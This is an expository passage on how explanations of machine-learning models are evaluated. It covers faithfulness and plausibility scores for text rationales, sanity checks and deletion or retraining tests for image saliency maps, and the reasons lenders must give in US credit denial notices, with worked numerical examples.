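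The other kind of system reads the whole text, and a separate method then scores each word's importance. The researchers compared three such methods on the same model. Attention uses the weights the model computes when it combines information from different words. The gradient method measures how strongly the output changes with small changes in each word's numerical representation. LIME repeatedly removes parts of the text, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. The researchers also ranked the words at random as a baseline. They averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words.

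| Dataset | Method | AUPRC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Movie Reviews | Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Movie Reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Movie Reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
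| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On movie reviews, attention agreed best with people, while LIME did best on both faithfulness measures. Across all seven datasets, attention had the highest AUPRC, the score for agreement with people, on five, and LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, one of the faithfulness scores, on six. An engineer who chose a method by its agreement with people would therefore usually have picked attention and lost some faithfulness. But on e-SNLI and FEVER, LIME did best on all three scores, so one method can do well on both agreement and faithfulness.

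Attention weights probably score poorly on faithfulness because the model computes them after mixing information from the surrounding words into its representation of each word. A high weight at the position of "delicious" may therefore reflect other words as well. On e-SNLI, attention had worse sufficiency than a random ranking.

LIME's lead deserves some caution because LIME and the faithfulness tests both work by removing words. This similarity may partly explain its results, as the proofs by Yeh and colleagues would suggest. The models were also weak on some datasets. For the clinical trials, attention matched the professionals' highlights far better than chance (0.506 against 0.014), yet removing the words it ranked highest had no effect on the score. That model classified poorly, so its output may not have depended much on the relevant evidence.

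DeYoung and colleagues considered the choice of measures unsettled, which was part of the reason they published the test data. They called their leaderboard a "results board" and favored no single score.

### Problems with the faithfulness scores

One problem is that the scores depend on the model as well as the explanation. Suppose a second model gives "positive" a score of 0.8 for an empty text and 0.9 for the full review. Highlighting nothing then gives a sufficiency of 0.1, the same as highlighting "delicious" gave with the first model. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found this effect in real data. Very short or empty human rationales seemed sufficient for classifying a comment as "no attack" because the model tended to predict that class anyway.

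The paper's remedy is to compare each score with the total fall when the whole text is missing. In the restaurant example, that fall is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4:

normalized comprehensiveness = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

normalized sufficiency = 1 − 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.75

Both measures now run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. "Delicious" accounts for three-quarters of what the text contributed, and the empty highlight for the second model gets 0. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) adopted normalized versions of both measures. Even so, the 2020 paper warns against comparing scores across models without care.

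A more serious problem is that a text with missing words is unlike what the model normally reads, so the model may react to the gaps instead of to the loss of information. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues exploited this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) to raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores dramatically without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. For example, the restaurant model could learn to recognize a sentence with a missing word, such as "The food was and the price somewhat fair", and drop its score to 0.1 whenever it meets one. Comprehensiveness for "delicious" would then jump from 0.3 to 0.8, although the model would treat every complete review as it did before.

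Someone could therefore train a model to score well on these tests without improving its explanations. The result matters less for an engineer who isn't trying to game the tests, but she still doesn't know how much of a measured fall comes from the missing evidence and how much from the strange text. DeYoung and colleagues reused the trained model for every deletion, whereas some tests for image heatmaps retrain or alter the model. Hsia and colleagues also inflated scores on EVAL-X, another set of measures, with a method that encodes the answer in its choice of highlights. For example, a method could highlight a comma in every positive review and a period in every negative one. This also weakens the idea that a system is faithful by construction if it predicts only from its own highlights. For that idea, DeYoung and colleagues assumed that the part that selects highlights and the part that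 predicts are independent, but if the two are trained together, they could develop such a code.

Researchers still use these measures. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to test whether removing bias from a model affects the faithfulness of its explanations. For assessments of teaching quality, *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) uses deletion tests to compare language models' own rankings of important sentences with those from SHAP, a widely used attribution method. Wide use makes results easier to compare but doesn't remove either problem.

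### Why a low plausibility score may be the model's fault

Unlike comprehensiveness, an overlap score needs highlights made by people, because nothing inside the model shows which words people would have chosen. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a system to withhold predictions that come with poor explanations, and collected five human judgments on each of 1,050 explanations. Even when they simulated judgments for medical data, they took the list of relevant features from clinical guidelines written by people.

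The human reference records good reasons for the correct answer, but a model may rely on bad ones. Suppose the restaurant model has learned that people who mention prices tend to leave good reviews. The word "price" adds 0.4 to its score, and no other word matters. A person marks "delicious" and "fair" in the review. Highlighting "price" gets a token F1 of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4, while highlighting "delicious" gets an F1 of 0.67 and a comprehensiveness of 0. The explanation that agrees more with the person misrepresents the model, and the other has a low F1 because the model relies on a bad reason.

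The engineer needs both scores to judge where a problem lies. Low overlap with high comprehensiveness suggests that the engineer should examine the model. High overlap with low comprehensiveness suggests that the explanation only looks right, though comprehensiveness may also be low because of a redundant word such as "tasty". If both scores are low, the explanation method may be at fault.

Even when the classifier correctly labels the review as positive, it may have done so for a bad reason. Stradiotti and colleagues note that models can make accurate and confident predictions from the wrong features. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation can also be faithful to the reasoning behind a wrong answer. Such an explanation may be what the editor needs to find the error.

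*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* scored human highlights as if they were explanations of a model, and found that they do not necessarily do well on faithfulness measures. The paper concludes that either the highlights or the measures may be at fault. A third possibility is that both are sound and the model relies on different words than people do.

### Experiments that measured plausibility and faithfulness separately

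Recent experiments suggest that agreement with people doesn't reliably predict faithfulness, so engineers can't measure just one of them. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, reports a correlation of −0.28 between AUPRC and a version of comprehensiveness for graded word scores. Rankings that agreed better with people were, if anything, slightly worse at identifying words whose removal mattered. The overlap scores didn't all correlate strongly with one another either. The correlation was 0.78 between IOU and token F1, but only 0.01 between IOU and AUPRC.

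The same study also showed annotators the text, the highlights and the model's predicted label, and had them rate the highlights' faithfulness from 1 to 5. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such ratings can't establish faithfulness.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, deliberately made explanations more plausible and checked what else changed. They used images because they could control which clues were available to the model. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained models to recognize the item. During training, an irrelevant clue often indicated the correct item. The clue was a colored square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole image, and at the strongest setting it matched the item 95 percent of the time. A model could therefore do well in training without learning much about clothing, and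 tests with random clues revealed this.

The researchers used the outline of the clothing item as the human reference. In some training runs, they penalized the model when its explanation highlighted anything outside the outline, or rewarded explanations that matched it. In others, they used the outline to change the images, for example to also train the model on the clothing alone. They then measured accuracy with random clues, reliance on the clothing, plausibility and faithfulness. They measured plausibility mainly as the share of the attribution that fell inside the outline. The faithfulness score was higher when changing the top-ranked parts of the image affected the output earlier and more strongly than changing the low-ranked parts.

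Training on the explanations mostly made the explanations look better. The share of the attribution inside the outline rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with random clues rose by 1.6 points at most. Changing the images raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, but improved plausibility less. It worked best when the clue was a square or a background, which the researchers could remove without touching the clothing. A tint also covered the clothing, so showing the clothing alone did not remove it.

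Faithfulness followed neither pattern. When the background clue was strongest, training on the clothing alone made one model, the image classifier ResNet18, more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods tested. For the other model, a vision transformer, faithfulness improved more often, but no training method was consistently best.

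The most revealing case is ResNet18 with the colored square at 95 percent, trained with all the methods combined. Accuracy with random clues improved, the model relied more on the clothing, and the explanations highlighted it more. The faithfulness scores fell, even though the heatmaps made the training look successful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had shifted further toward the clothing than the model had, so the model still responded to parts of the image that the explanations no longer highlighted.

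The images and the clues in them are artificial, so the effect sizes may not carry over to real photographs or to text. But whatever the exact numbers, training an explanation to match a human reference can make it more plausible while making it less accurate about what the model still uses. The researchers also warn against reading too much into a high faithfulness score. Before the extra training, an explanation that highlighted the colored square could score very well because the model relied on the square.

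## Heatmaps for image classifiers that look right and fail tests

Dembinsky and colleagues made heatmaps more plausible by training models on the outlines of objects. Some explanation methods produce convincing heatmaps without any such training. Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a small gray bird as a junco, and the heatmap traces the bird's outline. A viewer would probably conclude that the model recognized the bird by its shape. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that some methods draw nearly the same outline for a model that has learned nothing. ("Saliency map" is another name for this kind of heatmap.)

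### Randomizing the weights and the labels

The first of their two tests destroys what the model has learned. A neural network processes an image in layers, from the pixels at the bottom to the class scores at the top. The researchers replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, until none remained, and recomputed the heatmap for the same image after each step. They also randomized individual layers while leaving the others intact. A heatmap that depends on what the model learned should change a great deal.

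For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a zero might be labeled "seven". They then trained a new model until it reproduced more than 95 percent of these labels. Such a model can only memorize the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the heatmaps were the same as those from a model trained on the real diagnoses, the heatmaps could not have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

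The researchers compared the maps before and after mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They computed it both with and without the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class. They also used SSIM, an index that compares local patterns of light and dark. The largest model they tested was Inception v3, trained on the photo collection ImageNet. The others were networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

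| Method | How it scores pixels | With random weights | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how strongly the output changes with each pixel | Changed substantially | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | By gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but drops negative values on the way back through the network | Barely changed | Changed visibly but still highlighted most of the digit |
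| Gradient × input | By the gradient times the pixel's value | Outline remained, signs changed | Outline remained, signs changed |
| Integrated gradients | By gradients added up while the image fades in from black, times the pixel's value | Outline remained, signs changed | Outline remained, signs changed |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the outputs of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and its heatmaps also barely changed when the model's weights were randomized. Neither guided backpropagation nor Guided Grad-CAM could help an engineer find a fault in the model, since the heatmap would look nearly the same whether the model worked or not.

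Integrated gradients gave a less clear result. The bird remained recognizable in the map after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation reflected this similarity when they ignored the signs of the pixel values. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The map had therefore changed, but a viewer who sees only which pixels are bright would miss the change.

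### Why outlines appear without any learning

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model and no training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some heatmaps.

One reason they give for the similarity is that some methods multiply the gradient by the image itself. In pictures of white digits on a black background, every background pixel has the value 0, so its importance is 0 whatever the model has learned, and the heatmap shows the shape of the digit.

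The other reason is that convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, can make edges stand out in a gradient map even without training. For example, a filter might compute two times the left pixel minus the right pixel along a row with brightness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5. The network then sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Within the dark or the bright area, increasing a pixel's brightness by 1 raises one result by 2 and lowers another by 1, so the pixel's gradient is 1, except at the ends of the row. At the edge, the filter computes 2 × 1 − 5 = −3, which the network sets to zero. This removes the dark pixel's positive contribution and the bright pixel's negative one, leaving them with gradients of −1 and 2. Adebayo and colleagues derived this effect for a network with one layer and only suggest that something similar happens in deeper ones.

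Viewers like a heatmap that outlines the object because they would usually have pointed to the object themselves. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in such judgments. The model might have recognized a junco by its pale beak or by the snow behind it, and the outline would look equally sensible either way.

### Objections to the randomization test

Later critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model but dispute how much the test reveals. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results depend on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so a heatmap of the digit may be correct for a trained model and still appear for a random one. They designed tasks in which the correct heatmap would not simply outline everything in the image. In one, they put two photos side by side, such as an espresso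 and a baboon, and trained a model to name only the object from the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso with the trained model but both objects with a random one, so it passed the test it had failed before.

Their evidence consists mainly of example heatmaps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. For ordinary photos of single objects, however, a user still can't distinguish a trained model's heatmap from a random model's.

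Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They noticed that guided backpropagation does badly in randomization tests but clearly beats the gradient and integrated gradients in a perturbation test, which replaces the highlighted regions with blurred ones. They trace part of this gap to SSIM. Apart from small constants and a factor for average brightness, the index is

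similarity = 2 × covariance of the two maps / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2)

Covariance measures how much the maps rise and fall together. The formula gives 1 for two identical maps and 0 for two maps of unrelated noise. Since low similarity counts as a good result, random noise gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they score well.

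Binder and colleagues also point out that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the model unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, randomizing higher layers can't make the lake affect the output. When the researchers randomized a single layer in a network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, the outputs still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should stay similar too. This objection is weaker once all layers are random, and in the 2018 experiments guided backpropagation's heatmaps barely changed even then.

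Several of these critics had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that scores poorly on the randomization test, so they had a stake in the debate. But their argument about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on a preference for any method. They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects an explanation at all, but can't rank two methods that both pass. Adebayo and colleagues had offered the tests as a way to rule methods out, and hoped readers would not treat the results as a judgment on existing methods.

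Recent work mostly uses the test in this limited way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs it as a complementary diagnostic because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both randomization checks necessary but not sufficient. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a variant that makes the results more stable by averaging them over several noisy copies of the image.

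A method whose heatmaps look like outlines can still pass the randomization test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested a method whose maps can resemble an edge detector's. On 100 ImageNet photos, the correlation between the maps before and after complete randomization was only 0.278, and the overlap between the selected regions (intersection over union) was 0.042. Looking at a map is therefore a poor way to tell whether a method passes.

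### Deleting and inserting pixels

Perturbation tests change the image but not the model. For a deletion curve, the tester removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and records the model's score after each step, which should fall quickly. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so the score should rise quickly. These curves resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text, but track the score over many steps.

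Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, describe a common summary of the deletion curve, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). With L deletion steps, it is

AOPC = (sum of the falls from the original score after steps 1 to L) / (L + 1)

The tester then averages it over all images. Suppose the score for "junco" starts at 0.9, and deleting three patches in the order of one heatmap lowers it to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The falls from 0.9 are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the AOPC is 1.8 / 4 = 0.45. Another heatmap ranks the same patches in a worse order and gives scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, so its AOPC is 1.1 / 4 = 0.275. The tester can also delete the least important pixels first, in which case a lower AOPC is better.

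Deleting pixels raises the same problem as deleting words, since the model may react to the unfamiliar gaps. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the average color. A trained model's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to about 0.5 percent. A new model trained on photos altered the same way reached 63.53 percent, so much of the information needed to classify the photos was still there.

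### Removing pixels and training again

The remedy that Hooker and colleagues propose is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average color.
3. Train new models from scratch on the changed training images, and measure their accuracy on the changed test images.

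Better heatmaps should lead to lower accuracy. The researchers trained five models for each combination of method and removal level, and compared the methods with a random choice of pixels and an edge detector, neither of which uses anything the model has learned.

The best-known methods (the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) all did worse than the random choice on three photo datasets. Without retraining, the same methods had seemed to work. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than the random choice. Both compute heatmaps for many noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared heatmap values, while VarGrad takes the variance of the original values.

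Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar images, but it also changes what the test measures. A deletion curve shows whether the original model's output depends on certain pixels, while ROAR shows whether a new model can classify the images without them. Suppose the original model identifies juncos by the beak alone, and the heatmap faithfully highlights the beak. After the tester removes all beaks, the new model learns to use the tail feathers, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful heatmap gets a bad score.

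Hooker and colleagues knew about such redundancy and suggested removing pixels in stages, because accuracy should fall sharply once all the redundant features are gone. They also held that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) challenge the second claim in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. In their counterexample, each image has two pixels, and the first alone determines the correct label. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest gets the best possible score, because no model retrained on the second pixel alone can predict the label. But the map is the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them.

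To see whether this matters for real photos, Song and colleagues blurred existing heatmaps. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about the model. Yet one kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74. The likely reason is that blurred maps remove connected areas instead of scattered pixels. The researchers tested this with random removals from photos of 200 kinds of birds:

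| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after removing random pixels | Accuracy after removing one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Some of the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may come from the shape of the removed areas. Hooker and colleagues observed that both methods seemed to remove whole objects. A new model can fill in scattered gaps from neighboring pixels, but it can't recover a missing head.

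ROAR also requires a lot of computation, because every comparison requires new models. A later variant, ROAD, avoids 99 percent of the computation needed for retraining, according to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023). ROAD's developers had found that ROAR can rank methods differently depending on whether the tester removes the most or least important pixels first. Song and colleagues found that ROAD, too, favors blurred maps, in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons.

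### Measuring continuity

Users tend to assume that an explanation for one image also applies to others that look the same to them. Subhash and colleagues note that they can misuse an explanation if this assumption is wrong. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure of continuity in 2018 that compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input:

instability at x = largest value of (distance between E(x) and E(x′)) / (distance between x and x′)

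Here E(x) is the explanation for the image x, and x′ can be any image in a small neighborhood of x. Lower values are better.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, both of brightness 0.5, with attributions of 0.6 and 0.2. One neighbor has the first pixel at 0.6, so the image has changed by 0.1. If its attributions are 0.3 and 0.6, they have changed by √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Another neighbor has the second pixel at 0.7, a change of 0.2. Its attributions might be 0.6 and 0.3, a change of 0.1, so the ratio is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. If these were the only two neighbors, the instability would be the larger ratio, 5.

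Testers can't check every neighbor of a real image, so they try a sample, and the true maximum may be higher than any ratio in that sample. *VARSHAP* (2025) used ten random neighbors for each input. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the average and the largest change in the explanation over 20 slightly altered copies. The largest change matters where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

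An explanation method that returns the same map for every image gets an instability of 0, the best possible score for continuity. Tomsett and colleagues make this point about a map that gives every pixel the same importance. A good continuity score is therefore meaningful only alongside a test of faithfulness.

A bad score is also ambiguous, because the model's answer may have changed along with the explanation. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that existing measures can attribute a weakness of the network to the explanation method, and proposes a measure meant to separate the two. Without such a measure, an engineer can at least limit the test to neighboring inputs for which the model's output scores stay nearly the same.

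### Measuring consistency

To test continuity, the tester changes the image. To test consistency, they run the method again on the same image and model. Methods such as the gradient involve no chance, so they give the same result every time. LIME randomly chooses which parts of the image to remove, and these choices depend on a starting number called a seed, so the tester runs LIME with several seeds and compares the results.

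Suppose the first run ranks the junco's beak, eye and wing highest, and the second ranks the beak, eye and branch highest. The runs share two of four distinct regions, so their overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. With more runs, the tester averages the overlap over all pairs. If the order of all regions matters, the tester can use rank correlation instead. Letting LIME sample more altered images should make the runs more alike, though this takes more computation. Using the same seed every time would make the maps identical, but it would only hide the variation.

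Repeated runs also help with the randomization test. If a method's maps differ as much between two seeds as between a trained and a random model, the difference between the two models' maps may be due to chance. Repeated runs don't reveal noise in gradients, since the gradient gives the same noisy map every time. Continuity is a better test for this noise, which tends to change with small changes in the image. An edge detector is perfectly consistent, so consistency, like continuity, doesn't prove faithfulness.

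### Testing the tests

Tomsett and colleagues examined whether faithfulness measures themselves give dependable results. They borrowed their methods from psychology, where researchers check whether different raters agree about the same test. In their analogy, each image is a rater that ranks the explanation methods. They measured the agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

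An alpha of 1 means a measure ranks the methods in the same order for every image. If the observed disagreement is 0.4 and the disagreement expected by chance is 0.5, alpha is 0.2. The measure might still favor one method on average, but that would be little help to someone judging the heatmap for a single photo.

They tested AOPC and a measure that deletes one pixel at a time on one network that classifies small photos. The heatmaps came from four explanation methods and an edge detector. The scores varied widely and depended on details such as whether the tester replaced a deleted pixel with the average color or a random one. The measures were also unreliable for individual heatmaps, and did not all seem to capture the same quality. Shanklin and colleagues later showed that sound measures can rank explanations in opposite orders, so disagreement between measures isn't always a defect. Dependence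 on the replacement color is still a defect, and researchers often chose that color without giving a reason.

MetaQuantus, a framework that Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, tests measures of explanation quality by disturbing the explanation process. A measure's scores should stay almost the same after a minor disturbance and change clearly after a severe one. A measure that fails the first check is too sensitive to noise, and one that fails the second can't detect a bad explanation.

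A measure can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Hooker and colleagues found very little variation when they repeated ROAR's training runs, but Song and colleagues showed that ROAR consistently favors blurred maps. They advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are alongside the scores. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) cites Tomsett and colleagues' findings as a reason not to evaluate explanations by faithfulness alone. Adding other criteria is sensible as long as good scores on them can't offset a failed faithfulness test, because a map that doesn't depend on the model can still be continuous, consistent and pleasing to look at.

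## The reasons in a credit denial notice

When a lender in the United States turns down an applicant, the law requires it to explain why. The official text on this requirement covers both trustworthiness and comprehensibility. The reasons must match what the lender's model used, and the list should be short enough to help the applicant.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that takes "adverse action" must give the principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account and declining to raise a credit limit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the part of the rule under which it is not enough to cite internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

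The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, gives the details in its official interpretation. Five comments in its *Comment for 1002.9* matter most here, and the last column of the table relates them to the nine properties of Beckh and colleagues.

| Comment | Content | Related property |
|---|---|---|
| 9(b)(2)-1 | There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant | Compactness |
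| 9(b)(2)-2 | The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored | Faithfulness |
| 9(b)(2)-3 | The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant | Usability, which this comment limits |
| 9(b)(2)-4 | The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose relevance the applicant may not see | Completeness, and faithfulness ahead of plausibility |
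| 9(b)(2)-5 | Lenders may use various methods to select the reasons | None |

Comment 4 gives "age of automobile" as an example. An applicant may find it absurd that an old car counts against them, but if the lender's scoring system relied on the car's age, the lender must list it and cannot substitute a more plausible reason. A lender that used a credit score also cannot simply pass on the key factors that lowered the score, because those factors explain the score and not the lender's decision.

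The comments require less for comprehensibility than for trustworthiness. Under comment 3, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so the applicant has to work out whether the period was too short or too long. The limit of four reasons is advice, and the CFPB cites no experiment to support it.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the duty to two purposes. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. This works only if the reasons are faithful. Otherwise, a lender that used a model like the one in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment could blame missed payments when the model had relied on race. The second purpose is to teach applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their record or correct errors in it.

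### The rule since 2022

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued two circulars on decisions by complex models. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the circulars clarified that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to such decisions. The agency's sample notices include a checklist of stock reasons, such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided". Under the 2023 circular, lenders could not rely on this checklist if none of its items specifically and accurately gave the principal reason.

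The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. The reasons it gave in the Federal Register (2025) were general. It wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and that reduced the burden on companies. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and also announced that it was cutting its enforcement back to what the law requires.

A CFPB final rule then amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's auditing office, the changes concern disparate impact (neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group), the discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programs. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule left the notice duty in place and that neither the withdrawal nor the rule affected the comments in the table. Lenders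 must therefore still give applicants accurate reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to find those reasons in a complex model.

### Splitting the gap to an approved applicant

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, consider a model that estimates each applicant's probability of default, meaning the chance that they will fail to repay. The lender declines anyone above a threshold. The procedure has four steps:

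1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Group features that measure nearly the same thing into one factor, such as several counts of late payments.
3. Split the gap between the scores of the declined applicant and the reference among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares as the principal reasons.

Nair and colleagues use log-odds as the score, which is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of default. Credit models usually add up effects on this scale. If no factors interact, each factor's share in step 3 is the change in the score when the applicant's value replaces the reference value.

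With interactions, the effect of one factor depends on the values of the others. Let f be the score, and write A for the approved reference's value of a factor and D for the declined applicant's value. With two factors, the first one's share is

share of factor 1 = ½ × [f(D, D) − f(A, D)] + ½ × [f(D, A) − f(A, A)]

The first bracket is the effect of factor 1 when factor 2 already has the applicant's value, and the second bracket is its effect when factor 2 still has the reference value. The formula averages the two. With more factors, the lender considers every order in which the factors could switch from the reference's values to the applicant's, and averages the change each factor causes when it switches. This average is the factor's baseline Shapley value, and these values always add up to the whole gap. They are named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 used the same averaging to divide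 a group's gains among its members.

For K factors, the calculation requires the model's score for 2^K combinations of values. That makes 32 scores for five factors and about a million for twenty, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable.

Grouping related features avoids scoring applicants who could not exist. If the lender switched every feature separately, it might use the model to score someone with two seriously late accounts in the past six months but no late accounts in the past year. The model's score for such an applicant is unreliable. Tests that delete words or pixels have the same problem.

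### Two simulated denials

Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features that they grouped into five factors. They set the threshold at a 25 percent probability of default. They used the 75th percentile of each feature as the reference, which gave a probability of 1.6 percent. The table shows the results for two denials, in log-odds and as a share of the gap.

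| Factor | Applicant 1 (29.4% probability of default) | Applicant 2 (85.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Credit inquiries by lenders | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Balance | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Utilization (how much available credit is in use) | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

Two reasons cover nearly the whole gap for the first applicant, so a short notice leaves out little. For the second applicant, what a short notice includes depends on how the features are grouped. Before Nair and colleagues combined the features, the three largest shares belonged to the number of late accounts (1.850), the amount past due (1.712), and the length of credit history (1.565). A two-reason notice based on those shares would have listed the same problem twice and left out credit history, but after grouping it could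 include both.

Grouping can also make a reason too vague. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of grouping features about revolving credit, such as credit cards. A large share for this group doesn't show whether the problem is high utilization, a high balance or a low credit limit, so the lender still has to decide which to name. The same paper warns that even when the shares add up exactly to the gap, this doesn't show whether the lender chose a suitable reference.

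Nair and colleagues also constrained the model itself. They argue that a credit model should never treat more late payments as a sign of lower risk, because no lender could reasonably explain that to an applicant. They therefore trained a neural network in which six of the ten features could push the predicted risk in only one direction. On test data, its AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter) was 0.797, slightly better than the 0.787 of an unconstrained network. The constraints thus made the explanations more plausible without reducing accuracy. They also didn't make the explanations less faithful, because the model changed along with its explanations. The data were simulated, so it is unclear whether these results would hold for real borrowers.

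Nair and colleagues have a similar objection to models that divide applicants into boxes and give everyone in a box the same score, as decision trees do. Two applicants with almost identical records can land in different boxes, one approved and the other declined. The gap between their scores stays the same however close their records are, and the researchers see no way to justify it to the declined applicant. In terms of explanation properties, this is a lack of continuity that comes from the model. Models that combine many trees have smaller jumps in score but don't avoid the problem entirely.

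Nair and colleagues consider the five factors easier to explain than the ten features. They are probably right, but they didn't test whether applicants would understand such a notice or know what to do next.

### The choice of reference

Applicant 1 missed approval by only 0.22 on the log-odds scale, with a score of −0.88 against a threshold of −1.10. The reference score was −4.12, which is 3.24 below hers. The procedure divides up this entire 3.24 gap, but only about 7 percent of it lies between her score and the threshold. The rest is the difference between an applicant who would barely qualify and one who would qualify easily.

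This affects how useful the reasons are. Length of credit history has the largest share, but she can only lengthen it by waiting. The three inquiries lenders made about her in the past year contributed 1.010 to her score. If each contributed about a third of that, one fewer would have lowered her score by roughly 0.34, enough for approval. She would learn from the notice that inquiries mattered, but not that a single one had probably led to the denial.

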